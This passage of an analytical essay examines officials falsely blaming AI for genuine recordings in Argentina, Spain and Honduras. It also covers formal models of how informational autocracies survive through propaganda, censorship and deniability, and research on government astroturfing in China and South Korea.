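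A leaker might re-record a file through a loudspeaker to remove data that could identify her phone, and a forger might do it to hide traces of voice-cloning software, so the result gives little reason to believe either side more than before. It may, however, help Spagnuolo legally. Five experts for the prosecution objected to the laboratory's procedure, while his lawyers prepared a request to exclude the recordings.

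Newspapers reported the same finding very differently. El Diario Paraná's *El peritaje de Gendarmería en ANDIS no pudo confirmar la voz* (2026) explained that the laboratory had detected possible edits but had not proved that the recordings were false or AI-generated. SanJuan8's *Peritajes determinaron que los audios de Spagnuolo en la causa de ANDIS* called the recordings "not authentic" in its headline, although its summary said that the examiners had reached no definitive conclusion. Such a headline could help an official even if no expert had supported his claim.

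A Spanish corruption case shows that a recording is much easier to test when investigators have seized the files themselves. Police found audio files when they searched the property of Koldo García, an adviser to a former transport minister. The recordings helped send Santos Cerdán, a senior official of the governing Socialist party, to prison while he awaited trial. Cerdán's lawyers alleged manipulation, but based their argument on the files' history rather than on AI. Cerdán told the Senate that "a recording from 2019 cannot be made with a software of 2021", according to Ara's *Cerdán links his "persecution" to the amnesty* (2025).

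According to RUSSPAIN's *Spanish Supreme Court Verifies Authenticity of Audio Recordings in Koldo García Case*, Civil Guard examiners found no sign of alteration. They could not say with certainty when the files were created, but thought that updates to the phone's operating system could explain the mismatched dates. Cerdán's own experts conceded that restoring a backup or transferring the files between devices could have left the same traces, according to Ara's *Santos Cerdán submits a report*. The two sides could at least argue about specific software versions and dates, whereas in Argentina the second recording had destroyed much of the information needed for such an argument.

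### Honduras, 2026: recordings that may be partly real

*Could Honduras-gate be real?*, by Fowler, Dicker and Zhang, describes 37 recordings that an anonymous group claiming to consist of Honduran journalists began publishing on a Swiss-registered website in late April 2026. Many allegedly featured Juan Orlando Hernández, a former president of Honduras whom an American court convicted of drug trafficking in 2024 and Trump pardoned in December 2025. In one recording, a voice attributed to Hernández asks the current president, Nasry Asfura, for money to set up a digital media operation against political opponents in Honduras, Mexico and Colombia. The publishers presented the request as part of an international plan to return Hernández to power and destabilise left-wing governments.

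The broadcaster Canal Red said it had checked the recordings with Phonexia Voice Inspector, a forensic program. People's World's *Hondurasgate* reports that people close to Hernández and some right-wing media suggested the recordings were deepfakes. A report republished by IRTF Cleveland noted that Will Freeman, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, also questioned the story. Nobody has established that the recordings are genuine, so it would be wrong to count the deepfake suggestions as false claims about AI.

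The publishers' authentication was in doubt too. Phonexia, which makes the program they said they used, told people looking into the case that it had not helped verify the recordings, according to *Hondurasgate* (2026), an analysis of three of them prepared after a request from the Honduran news site Criterio. The publishers could still have run the program without Phonexia's involvement. But the result would then depend on how well they used it, and readers couldn't rely on the company's reputation.

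Two teams, DeepMedia and Cauth AI, examined the three recordings. DeepMedia, which had also tested the Tamil Nadu clips, at first reported signs of manipulation in all three recordings. After a more detailed review, it classified the first, the request for money, as "probably real". Cauth AI also judged that recording real. Both teams thought the other two might be artificial or altered. In one, the voice discusses using force and violence to control Honduras, and in the other it talks about enlisting churches to blame the left for past events.

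Cauth AI found that the silent moments in the first recording were about 250 times louder than those in the second. Real rooms and telephone lines have background noise, so unusually clean silence can indicate a cloned voice. The team also noticed a change about 14 seconds into the second recording, which might mean that the speaker moved, the recording device changed, or somebody joined two pieces of audio.

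Neither team considered this conclusive. Cauth AI relied on automatic tools and did not listen to the recordings. Some of those tools may not have been trained on compressed, telephone-like audio. DeepMedia combined the three files and converted them to another format before testing, which could have affected the result. It also warned that forgers often add a telephone effect to hide signs of AI.

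If the first recording is genuine and the others are not, the fakes may have helped Hernández by discrediting the real one. This would have the same effect as the strategy of paying for clumsy forgeries, but no evidence shows that he was involved. A political opponent could also have mixed fakes with a real recording to make the scandal larger. If all the recordings are fake, Hernández is a victim, and his allies are right to say so.

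People acted on the recordings despite the dispute. In May 2026 the criminal complaint *Denuncia Contra Juan Orlando Hernandez* (2026) described their authenticity as corroborated and asked Honduras to seek Hernandez's extradition from the United States, where he was still living. Extradition would depend mainly on whether the two governments wanted it, and the recordings implicated Honduras's president in the alleged plan.

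### What happened to the officials

| Person and place | What analysts or others established | Reception of the denial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiagarajan, India, 2023 | Second clip authentic; first disputed | Not measured | Moved from finance to a lesser ministry |
| Ardol, Sudan, 2023 | Recording authentic | Two of 105 popular replies accepted it | Effect on his career unclear |
| Macron's adviser, France, 2025 | Video genuine | Reporters disproved it | President's office admitted the truth |
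| Trump, United States, 2025 | Staff had treated the video as real | Not measured | No evident penalty |
| Spagnuolo, Argentina, 2025–2026 | Authenticity undetermined | Divided experts and judges | Lost his post before the denial; criminal case continued |
| Oshiomhole, Nigeria, 2026 | Fact-checkers found no sign of AI | The woman in the video contradicted it | Effect on his career unclear |
| Hernández, Honduras, 2026 | One recording probably real, two possibly manipulated | Not measured | Complaint sought extradition; still in the United States in May 2026 |

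None of these cases shows that an AI claim kept an official in office. Thiagarajan stayed in the cabinet but lost his ministry, and Spagnuolo had already lost his post. Trump and Macron faced only embarrassment. The clearest potential benefit is to Spagnuolo in court, where he might succeed by persuading a judge that nobody can prove the recordings are real, even if the public doesn't believe they are fake.

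These cases are weak evidence of how often the tactic works, because successful denials are the hardest to identify. Evidence that helps prove a recording genuine, such as a clear original or a willing witness, also makes a false denial more likely to fail.

In a hypothetical example, officials falsely blame AI for 100 genuine recordings, and the denial works in half the cases. Analysts manage to authenticate 40 of the 50 recordings where the denial failed, but only ten of the 50 where it worked. Anyone who studied only the authenticated recordings would find ten successes in 50 cases and conclude that the tactic works one time in five, when it really works half the time. Any list of proven false claims is likely to have some bias of this kind.

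The known cases leave out recordings that never became public. An editor who receives a leaked recording from an anonymous source may not publish it because she can't authenticate it and expects the official to blame AI. The official then benefits without having to deny anything. Sam Gregory, the executive director of Witness, told Rest of World that the liar's dividend was forcing journalists and fact-checkers to choose which stories to verify. Nobody knows how many genuine recordings they have set aside, or how many of those they would have published before voice cloning.

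Some failed attempts to blame AI also go uncounted. A mayor whose claim is quickly disproved may never appear in the national news, and the Macron adviser's suggestion became known only because a journalist described it afterwards. Famous cases tend to involve national politicians and unusual recordings, so they may not resemble the more common disputes over local contracts or police conduct.

A better count would include each recording when it appears, before anyone knows whether it is real. It would also include officials who stayed silent or denied the act without blaming AI, so that researchers could compare what happened to them with what happened to officials who blamed AI. If some recordings remained unresolved, researchers could calculate the results twice, first assuming that all of those were genuine and then that all were forged. The count would still miss leaks that editors never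 published, unless newsrooms kept a record of what they rejected and why.

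## How rulers survive by managing what the public believes

An official who blames AI for a recording is trying to survive one scandal, but a ruler may need people to believe for years that he governs well. Deniability should help him most in regimes where that belief, more than the police, keeps him in office. Political scientists call these regimes informational autocracies. Guriev and Treisman (2015) built a mathematical model of them in *How Modern Dictators Survive*. They had in mind leaders such as Erdoğan in Turkey and Fujimori in Peru, whose intelligence chief, Montesinos, bribed the television channels.

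### What the public can see

The model has a ruler, a small informed elite and the general public. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. A competent ruler can defend the country and help the economy grow, or at least not harm it. The elite, which might include newspaper owners and journalists, knows whether the ruler is competent, but the public doesn't. The public will overthrow him if it decides he is incompetent, whereas the elite is too small to do so alone.

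People judge the ruler by three things. They know their own living standards, including public services. They see state propaganda, which may or may not make a convincing case for him. And they may hear an accusation from the elite. An incompetent ruler can pay for better propaganda, for censors to block accusations, or for bribes to keep the elite quiet, which Guriev and Treisman call co-optation. Whatever he spends on these leaves less for everyone else:

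national income = living standards + propaganda + censorship + bribes

An incompetent ruler can deceive the public because people can observe their living standards but not national income or the ruler's other spending. In a good year, he can hold living standards down to the level of a bad year and spend the difference on managing information. To the public, he then looks like a competent ruler who has had bad luck.

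In the model, propaganda can persuade people even though everyone knows that rulers have reason to lie. A competent ruler can show his competence without spending anything, while an incompetent one has to pay for convincing fakes and may fail, so convincing propaganda is some evidence of competence. Russian polling that Guriev and Treisman cite fits this account. In 2015, 69% of Russians got their national news mostly from state television. Only 21% thought it gave a full and objective picture, but another 46% thought they could still get a lot of useful and objective information from it.

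### Censorship or bribes

Suppose that a good year brings in B more than a bad one. Propaganda that is certain to convince costs F, and blocking every accusation costs S if the whole elite speaks out. An incompetent ruler survives only if his propaganda convinces people and they hear no accusation. If he relies on censors, he does best to split B equally between censorship and propaganda, and his chance of survival is

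B² / (4FS)

If he bribes the elite, he needs no censors. But the elite comes in several groups, and anyone who takes the money gives up some chance of a better ruler. She will accept only if her bribe is at least

(Vq − K) × (how much her group's silence raises his chance of survival)

Here V is what a competent ruler is worth to her, q is the chance that a replacement would be competent, and K is what a revolution would cost her. When propaganda is effective, her accusation matters more, because little else would reveal the truth. The price of silence therefore rises in proportion to his spending on propaganda. If the bribes cost a times as much as the propaganda, his chance of survival is

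B / (F(1 + a))

Neither method works unless the public will put up with bad-year living standards. When people see these together with convincing propaganda and no accusation, they keep the ruler only if they think the chance that he is competent is at least

q − K/V

This is the chance that a new ruler would be competent, minus an allowance for the cost of revolution.

In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The co-optation equilibrium requires B < 4S/(1 + a), because a ruler with more money would do better to stop paying bribes and hire censors. The censorship equilibrium requires a > 2, so that bribes are expensive, and B < 4S(a/2 − 1)/(a − 1).

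As an invented example, let B be 10, F and S be 20 each, and a be 2.5. A ruler who censors spends 5 on propaganda and 5 on censors. Each works a quarter of the time, so he survives about 6% of the time. A ruler who bribes the elite spends about 7.1 on bribes and 2.9 on propaganda, and survives 14% of the time. Both equilibria are possible with these numbers, and Guriev and Treisman show that whenever both are possible, the ruler does better with bribery. But a ruler who censors may be unable to switch, because his heavier propaganda makes speaking out matter more, and the elite would demand about 9.4 of his 10 to keep quiet.

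Suppose that half of rulers are competent, and that competent rulers have good years 90% of the time and incompetent ones 50% of the time. People revolt if they put the chance that the ruler is competent below 45%. Of 1,000 rulers, 50 are competent but have a bad year. Another 250 are incompetent but have a good year, and about 16 of these use censorship and propaganda successfully. People who see poor living standards, convincing propaganda and no accusation should therefore put the chance that the ruler is competent at 50 in 66, or 76%. If he survives a second such year, this rises to 91%. An incompetent ruler can thus gain a reputation for competence while living standards stay low, because the public knows that few incompetent rulers manage to appear competent.

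In another, harsher equilibrium, the public accepts only the living standards of a good year. Every incompetent ruler then loses power, and so does any competent ruler who has a bad year.

The ruler can also spend money on police to make revolution harder. In the model, he spends only as much on police as he must for the other methods to work, because those methods are cheaper. In *A theory of informational autocracy*, the published version of the model, Guriev and Treisman (2020) concluded that informational autocracy replaces violent dictatorship once the informed elite is large enough, and that democracy replaces both when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor.

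### Evidence for a less violent kind of dictator

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) compared this account with data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. They used more than 950 sources to estimate how many people each regime killed or imprisoned for political reasons. Among leaders who took office in the 1980s, 62% presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who took office in the 1970s to 16% of those who took office in the 2000s.

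Human rights groups watch governments more closely than they used to, so better reporting should make the fall in violence look smaller than it was. The fall is also steeper among countries that had no civil wars. But less killing doesn't show that rulers replaced violence with deception. Guriev and Treisman themselves mention the end of the Cold War and outside pressure over human rights as other possible causes.

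They also counted words in speeches to the general public by seven openly violent dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders.

| Share of words about | Violent dictators | Informational autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.41% | 0.51% | 0.65% |
| Economic performance | 0.99% | 2.28% | 1.87% |
| Public services | 0.12% | 0.58% | 0.32% |

The informational autocrats sounded much more like democratic leaders than like Stalin or Franco. The differences between them and the violent dictators are unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison included only five informational autocrats. Guriev and Treisman chose these five mostly because they had killed and imprisoned few people, and partly because their speeches were available. Several of the violent dictators also ruled decades earlier, so changes in how politicians speak could account for some of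 the gap.

The most direct test uses the Gallup World Poll, which surveyed about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries between 2006 and 2017. If rulers deceive the public but not the elite, the elite should think less of those rulers than the public does. Guriev and Treisman treated people with a university-level education as the elite. In authoritarian states this group approved of the national leadership less than others did, while in established democracies it approved more. The elite were also more aware of censorship. Where the press was free, both groups saw it as equally free, but in the most censored countries the less educated were up to eight percentage points more likely to think the media had a lot of freedom.

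Better information may explain these gaps, but education may also change what people want from a government, or how safe they feel criticising it to an interviewer. The highly educated in authoritarian states were more satisfied with their lives than other people, so general unhappiness can't explain their lower approval. Having a degree is only a rough proxy for belonging to the group that knows the ruler's true abilities.

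Rulers also change their methods. Guriev and Treisman concede that Turkey may have returned to open dictatorship after the 2016 coup attempt, when Erdoğan's government detained tens of thousands of people. Some researchers doubt that persuasion replaces force at all. Gitmez, Molavi and Sonin argue that propaganda and repression complement each other and often increase together, according to Talgatova's review of the field, *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026). If so, a ruler who becomes better at deception may also become more violent.

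### When accusations get through but people don't believe them

Guriev and Treisman did not consider false claims that evidence is AI-generated, so extending their model to cover them is an inference. Their model assumes that nobody can make a convincing case against a competent ruler, so a single uncensored accusation proves that the ruler is incompetent. That assumption fails now that enemies can easily fake a damaging recording of a competent ruler.

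Suppose people therefore dismiss half of all true accusations. With the same invented numbers as before, the ruler no longer needs censors and does best by spending all 10 on propaganda, which then convinces people half the time. He needs the propaganda to work and people to dismiss the accusation, so he survives 25% of the time, compared with 6% under censorship and 14% under bribery. Censors stop being worth their cost once people dismiss more than a third of true accusations, and bribes once they dismiss more than 40%. Below 40%, bribes get cheaper as people dismiss more accusations, because members of the elite give up less by keeping quiet when they are less likely to be believed.

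Deniability could therefore replace censorship, and the country might even look freer. Newspapers could publish what they liked, journalists would stay out of prison, and Freedom House might raise the country's press freedom rating.

But a rational public would adjust, gradually giving less benefit of the doubt to a ruler who is too good at explaining away evidence. If an incompetent ruler can survive a good year 25% of the time, about 62 of the 250 incompetent rulers with good years survive. The chance that a ruler who looks good despite poor living standards is competent then falls to 50 in 112, or about 44%. People revolt below 45%, so they would overthrow him even though nobody believed the accusation. If revolution were harder, people might keep him at first, but after a second poor year the same calculation would put the chance that he is competent at only 39%.

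The ruler keeps the gain if people don't realise how many true accusations they dismiss, because they would still put the chance that he is competent at 76%. Whether deniability entrenches rulers in this model depends on how well people understand their own mistakes.

Cheap fakes also affect propaganda. If F falls from 20 to 5, a censoring ruler again survives 25% of the time, and the public's belief in his competence again falls to 44%. In a related result, Guriev and Treisman find that when propaganda becomes cheaper, the elite's accusations matter more and buying its silence costs more, so rulers are more likely to need censors. If every ruler could produce convincing evidence of competence at no cost, people would learn nothing from it. Someone who has learned to doubt a recording of a bribe may also doubt footage of the president opening a hospital.

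In the extreme case, people would learn nothing from propaganda or accusations and would judge the ruler by living standards alone. With the numbers above, they would put the chance that he is competent at 64% in a good year and 17% in a bad one. They would keep him in good years and remove him in bad ones, whether or not he was competent, so he would have no reason to spend anything on censors, bribes or propaganda. Exposure would no longer threaten him, but he still couldn't hide a recession. Guriev and Treisman point out that people who have lost their jobs or taken pay cuts know about a downturn whatever the government tells them.

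These results depend on a public that reasons perfectly, revolts as soon as it has cause, and treats corruption as a sign of incompetence. Some voters, though, may think that a corrupt minister runs the economy well. Edmond and Lu's model of confusion is more worrying, because in it a politician can gain by making people less certain, without persuading them that he is competent. Which model fits better probably depends on whether people who no longer trust any evidence blame the ruler for that or stay at home.

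Guriev and Treisman also consider people who receive slightly garbled messages, so that even a competent ruler sometimes seems to face an accusation. If there is also a middle level of income, the public may forgive one bad sign. In an average year, it might keep the ruler if either his propaganda is convincing or it hears no accusation. This part of their model is the closest to deniability, and it suggests that a ruler benefits most from doubtful evidence when the economy is doing moderately well.

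### Hiding violence

Deniability might also make violence more attractive. In the model, an incompetent ruler can save money on bribes by threatening members of the elite, but if the public finds out, it will infer that he is incompetent, because a competent ruler wouldn't need to threaten anyone. He therefore uses threats only if discovery is unlikely. Ordering a beating would be less risky if he could dismiss footage of it as AI-generated.

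Violence has sometimes backfired on rulers when it was exposed. In 2000 a tape apparently implicated President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine in the killing of a journalist. It set off protests that, according to Guriev and Treisman, ultimately led to the Orange Revolution. They also cite a study of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protesters between 1989 and 2011 that each killed more than 25 people. The violence brought more people into the protests in 30% of cases and caused members of the security forces to defect in 17%. Most crackdowns thus did not backfire in either way, but a ruler who depends on popularity might still avoid the risk.

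Rulers already disguise repression without AI, for example by charging opponents with adultery, disrupting traffic or illegal elk hunting. Talgatova reports studies, including her own, which found that disguised repression can reduce public support for dissidents more than open repression does. A ruler who can bring such charges does not need AI to hide his motives. AI would help him more in responding to clear video of the violence itself, which such charges cannot explain away.

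### Fear, friction and flooding

Real censorship takes more forms than the model's single payment for blocking messages. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, whose work Talgatova summarises, distinguishes three: fear, friction and flooding. Fear of punishment deters people from publishing or reading something. Friction makes information slow or awkward to reach, for example by slowing a website. Flooding surrounds information with so much other material, including posts by paid commenters, that people overlook it.

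Friction and flooding work partly because people may not notice them. Roberts found that Chinese internet users looked for ways around the censors when the government blocked a website outright, but not when it only made searching harder. Talgatova concludes from this research that people resist censorship only if they know about it and want the missing information enough to look for it.

A ruler who falsely claims that a recording is AI-generated draws attention to it. He loses the advantage of friction (making information harder to reach), which keeps most people from ever hearing the accusation, but he avoids the suspicion that censorship arouses.

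A ruler can also combine denial with censorship. Once he has called a recording fake, he may gain more by making a forensic report on it hard to find than by hiding the recording. The people who care most will look for the report, while everyone else hears the accusation and the denial. In 2014, Erdoğan's government called recordings of his phone calls a montage and also blocked Twitter and YouTube.

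Flooding is the closest of the three to deniability. A ruler who releases a dozen crude forgeries of himself floods the public with material and also makes the genuine recording less believable. But ordinary flooding works by distraction. Talgatova describes studies in which Chinese and Russian outlets used celebrity gossip and human-interest stories to attract readers. Distracted readers never ask whether the recording is real, whereas a denial makes those who hear it aware of the question.

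When a ruler denies that a recording is real, who delivers the denial may matter more than how well the recording could have been faked. Bocskay (2025), in *Why Misinformation Thrives in Autocracies*, reports from a study of Turkey that belief in misinformation depended on party loyalty and on which television channels people watched, but not on social media. A ruler with friendly channels could therefore have an advantage over a rival with a social media account, because the channels could repeat "it is a montage" every evening to the people most willing to accept it.

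### Does information control keep rulers in office?

*Disinformation and Regime Survival* (Sato and Wiebrecht, 2024) makes the broadest comparison so far, using experts' ratings of how often governments in 148 countries spread false information to their own people between 2000 and 2022. In autocracies, the predicted chance of a move towards democracy beginning in a given year was about 10% at the lowest level of government disinformation and about zero at the highest. In democracies, the predicted chance of a decline beginning rose from about zero to 7% over the same range.

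Sato and Wiebrecht's result for autocracies held up in most of their checks, but it may not mean that lying keeps rulers in power. A secure ruler can lie more freely, and would have been unlikely to face democratisation anyway. They tried to separate cause from effect by using how countries communicated in 1500 to predict internet access today. This addresses the influence of the internet, but it does not test disinformation in the same way. They also expected disinformation to discourage pro-democracy protests and encourage pro-regime rallies, but neither effect appeared in autocracies once they made the adjustment for internet access. Their data end in 2022, before convincing voice clones became cheap.

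Studies of individual countries disagree about how information control affects dissent. Talgatova quotes an earlier review as saying that "virtually every conceivable relationship has been found" between the two. In some studies information control silenced people, while in others it provoked them or had no effect. She concludes that researchers still lack a definitive account of its long-term effects on public opinion and regime stability.

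### What AI has changed so far

Researchers disagree about how much AI helps rulers stay in power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, makes them cheaper and obscures who is accountable for them. *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era*, by Félix, Duarte and colleagues, notes a documented correlation between AI use and a fall in social unrest, but finds that no theory yet fully explains it.

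AI has helped propagandists most clearly by making them more efficient. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues studied people who made or fought online propaganda in India and Taiwan. They found that AI helped propagandists work across languages and formats and avoid detection, but that deception was not its main use. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (2026), Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley found that political elites in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey had adopted the technology to very different degrees. They criticised other researchers for assuming that it would transform propaganda everywhere.

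These findings matter for the model because F is the cost of convincing people, and AI has mainly reduced the cost of producing material. Talgatova cites a similar argument by Simon and Altay that fears of mass manipulation are overblown, because people are hard to persuade and already have more to read and watch than they can take in. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make many people admire an incompetent ruler, but it is less reassuring about deniability, because a denial only has to create enough doubt to satisfy people who would rather not act.

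State-controlled media may also influence the answers people get from AI. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues on countries with tight control of the media. It found that major language models rate governments more favourably when people ask in those countries' national languages, because the models learned from state-controlled text. If people in such a country ask a chatbot whether a recording is genuine, the government's denials may influence the answer. The finding makes this plausible but does not show that it happens.

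The argument that AI's help to rulers is overstated mostly concerns surveillance. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats to the regime. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then ignore most warnings or harass thousands of citizens who have done nothing. A system with a higher threshold for flagging people would flag fewer innocent ones but miss more real threats.

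This argument is convincing about predicting who will rebel, though its exact numbers matter less than they seem to. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would reduce the 10,000 to about 100, and some regimes don't mind harassing innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding a known person. They also argue that people change their behaviour once they know how the system works, which would make even two checks less reliable over time.

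An older objection is that repression spoils the data. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduced the abstract of a paper on the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", which argues that frightened citizens hide what they think, so AI trained on their behaviour learns less. When the economist Gomes (2026) simulated the consequences for growth, a deeply autocratic regime could keep advancing in AI only if its surveillance worked well. Otherwise, AI technology, output and welfare all declined.

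Blaming a machine can also fail. In 2022, people in the Chinese province of Henan tried to travel to protest about frozen bank deposits, and officials reportedly turned their health codes red, a status meant for people at risk of spreading Covid. Officials might have denied any political purpose, because the code looked like an automatic medical judgment. That excuse might have worked for one person, but it was hard to believe when so many people with the same grievance got red codes. Anastasopoulos and Lian count the episode among the failures that made people angry at the system.

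Technology did not save the Iranian government in January 2026 either. Women had kept defying the dress code despite AI cameras that detected violations, and millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. The government had failed to persuade the public, and claiming that the footage was fake could not have convinced people who had been in the streets.

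Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise despite advanced surveillance, though they acknowledge that there might have been even more without it. They also argue that autocrats need some public trust, so a general loss of trust could hurt them too. In their view, AI is more useful to governments that are still becoming authoritarian, which can now buy surveillance systems that China took decades to build. The same may be true of deniability, because an elected leader who faces a free press has more use for a reason to dismiss recordings than an established dictator who controls every channel and can keep most of them off the air.

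A dictator's most important audience may be people inside the regime rather than the public. Regime insiders remove most authoritarian leaders who lose power, note Yoo and Moon (2025) in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, which studies how autocrats use online disinformation against rivals in the elite. Guriev and Treisman suggest that their model can also describe this situation, with top generals and ministers as the informed elite, and the officers and soldiers they would need for a coup as the uninformed public. A general who heard the ruler order a killing knows that a recording of the order is real. But he can't act alone, and he may keep quiet if the ruler has persuaded the soldiers that AI made the recording.

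## Fake supporters and hidden sponsors

A general who knows a recording is real may keep quiet about it if the soldiers appear to believe the ruler's denial, even if they don't. The ruler could create that appearance by, for example, having his staff post thousands of comments under the names of ordinary citizens. Centrally organised activity that looks like spontaneous support from ordinary people is called astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass.

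Fake supporters can do several things for a minister that his own denial can't. They can repeat the denial until it sounds familiar. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes campaigns that post one message repeatedly from many accounts, and notes that people tend to judge a statement truer after seeing it more than once. Fake supporters can also talk about something else until the public loses interest in the recording. They can make the minister look more popular than he is, which may discourage people who would act against him only if they expected others to join them. If somebody exposes the accounts, the minister can deny any involvement.

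### China's fabricated comments

The best evidence of how a government uses fake supporters comes from two years of leaked emails, which an anonymous blogger published in December 2014. They came from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) was the first systematic analysis of the archive. Of the 2,341 emails, 1,208 contained copies of posts, and many of these emails were from commenters claiming credit for finishing an assignment. Together they contained 43,757 posts known to be the government's work.

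Chinese internet users call these commenters the "50-cent party" because of a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. King and colleagues found no evidence of such payments. Nearly all the commenters worked for government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, and probably wrote the posts as part of their jobs. The researchers found no sign that bots had written any of the posts.

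In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, none argued with anybody or taunted a foreign country, although most journalists and academics, including King and colleagues, had thought that the commenters argued with the government's critics. About 80% of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. The posts came in bursts, often when officials had reason to fear that people would gather in the streets. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, in 2013, the district office sent an email about the unrest at 5.30 pm. By 8 pm it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development.

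To study other districts, King and colleagues needed to recognise government commenters without looking at what they wrote. In Zhanggong, many of the known accounts posted little besides government comments and advertising. King and colleagues identified these accounts by looking for ones that had commented on or forwarded the local government's own posts and had ten or fewer followers. When they applied the same criteria to 100 randomly chosen counties, 64% of the posts they found were cheerleading, and only about 8% were arguments or taunts.

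The researchers then checked the rules by asking the commenters. Posing as ordinary users, they sent private messages that praised a comment and asked whether the writer had any experience with "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who answered, 59% of the suspected commenters said yes, as did 57% of the commenters named in the leak and 19% of other users. Because the first two figures are so close, the rules probably worked well, although only 6.5% of the people contacted replied.

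King and colleagues estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million comments a year. They started from 30,215 leaked posts written over one year. The archive contained only about a fifth of Zhanggong's dedicated accounts, so they scaled up to about 154,000 posts for the district. They then assumed the number of posts per internet user was about the same in the rest of the province and the rest of China. The total therefore depends heavily on one district being typical, and is better read as "hundreds of millions" than as 448 million.

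More than half of these comments went on government websites. The remaining 212 million went on commercial sites, where they made up roughly one in 380 of about 80 billion posts a year. (The article says one in 178, apparently because it also counts the comments on government sites.) At that rate, the comments could distract people only if many appeared at once, which may be why they came in bursts.

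King and colleagues inferred the government's purpose from the content and timing of the posts, and did not measure whether they distracted anyone. An official with a quota of comments to write might also choose cheerleading, such as praise for martyrs, because it is easy and can't get him into trouble. But this would not explain the bursts of posts after riots, so distraction remains the better explanation.

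A denial draws attention to the accusation, so a government with such a staff might try distraction first. It might call a recording a fake only after too many people had heard it for distraction to work.

The Chinese government lost its deniability when the operation was exposed, but it carried on and seems to have suffered little harm. According to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, a draft of the study reached the press before publication, and the pro-government newspaper Global Times responded with an editorial defending public opinion guidance as necessary and saying that the Chinese people agreed. King's team downloaded the online discussion of the editorial and found that about 80% of commenters opposed the practice.

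### South Korea and the search for coordinated accounts

An elected government has more to fear from exposure. Before South Korea's presidential election in December 2012, agents of the National Intelligence Service posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter to help the governing party's candidate, Park Geun-hye, who won. In 2018, after Park had lost office over a different scandal, the Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for Won Sei-hoon, who had run the agency, over the operation. The verdict came too late for voters to take it into account in 2012.

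The political scientist Franziska Keller and three colleagues found that they could distinguish the agency's accounts from real citizens' accounts by how the agency's accounts acted together. They attributed this to the workers' laziness. A campaign's organiser wants hundreds of convincing citizens, each with their own opinions, but checking every account would be expensive, so employees who want to finish their shift copy and paste.

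The same researchers tested this idea more widely in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022). They collected 46 campaigns, including the South Korean one and all those Twitter had disclosed by February 2021, and focused on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts whenever both posted or retweeted the same message within a minute of each other. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had at least one link. In the American campaign of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts, the figure was over 80%, compared with about 1% of ordinary American users. Accounts in many campaigns also posted mainly during office hours and little at weekends.

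The method did not misclassify a real movement as fake. In Germany, influencers and ordinary users openly encouraged one another to post in favour of Covid-19 vaccination. Their accounts showed about as little of this coordination as those of randomly chosen users, because real supporters vary what they say and pick up ideas from friends over several days.

These results may make detection look easier than it is, because Twitter could disclose only the campaigns it had caught, and clumsy campaigns are easier to catch. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* looked at how often accounts shared the same link almost simultaneously. Two campaigns from 2019, one Chinese and one Iranian, showed little or none of this behavior compared with ordinary accounts, though later campaigns from both countries did show it. Detection also shows only that accounts are working together,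 not who ordered the work. Leaked emails identified those responsible in Zhanggong, and a criminal investigation identified them in South Korea.

### Why trolls can sway voters who know about them

A troll farm is a group of coordinated accounts that pose as real people or reliable news sources. In *Troll Farms*, Denter and Ginzburg (2024) show mathematically that a campaign of fake messages can succeed even when voters are fully rational and know about the campaign.

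In their model, the government is either competent or incompetent, and voters initially think the two are equally likely. Each voter receives one message about the government, such as a piece of news or a stranger's experience. Genuine messages tend to be favourable if the government is competent and unfavourable if it isn't. Voters differ in how sure they must be of its competence before they vote for it.

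The troll farm, which wants the government to win, can replace genuine messages with fakes that look the same but contain no information. For each type of voter, it chooses how many messages to replace and whether the fakes are favourable to the government. Voters can't tell which messages are fake, but they know how many are and which way the fakes lean, and they adjust their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

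Messages in the model can have any strength, but an invented example with only good and bad messages shows the main idea. Suppose genuine messages are right 80% of the time, and a sceptical voter supports the government only if she thinks it is at least 60% likely to be competent. Without trolls, a good message raises her belief to 80%, so she supports the government. But if the government is incompetent, only 20% of sceptics receive a good message.

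Now suppose that trolls replace half of the messages to sceptics with good ones. The share of sceptics who see a good message is then 90% under a competent government and 60% under an incompetent one. After a good message, a sceptic's belief is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

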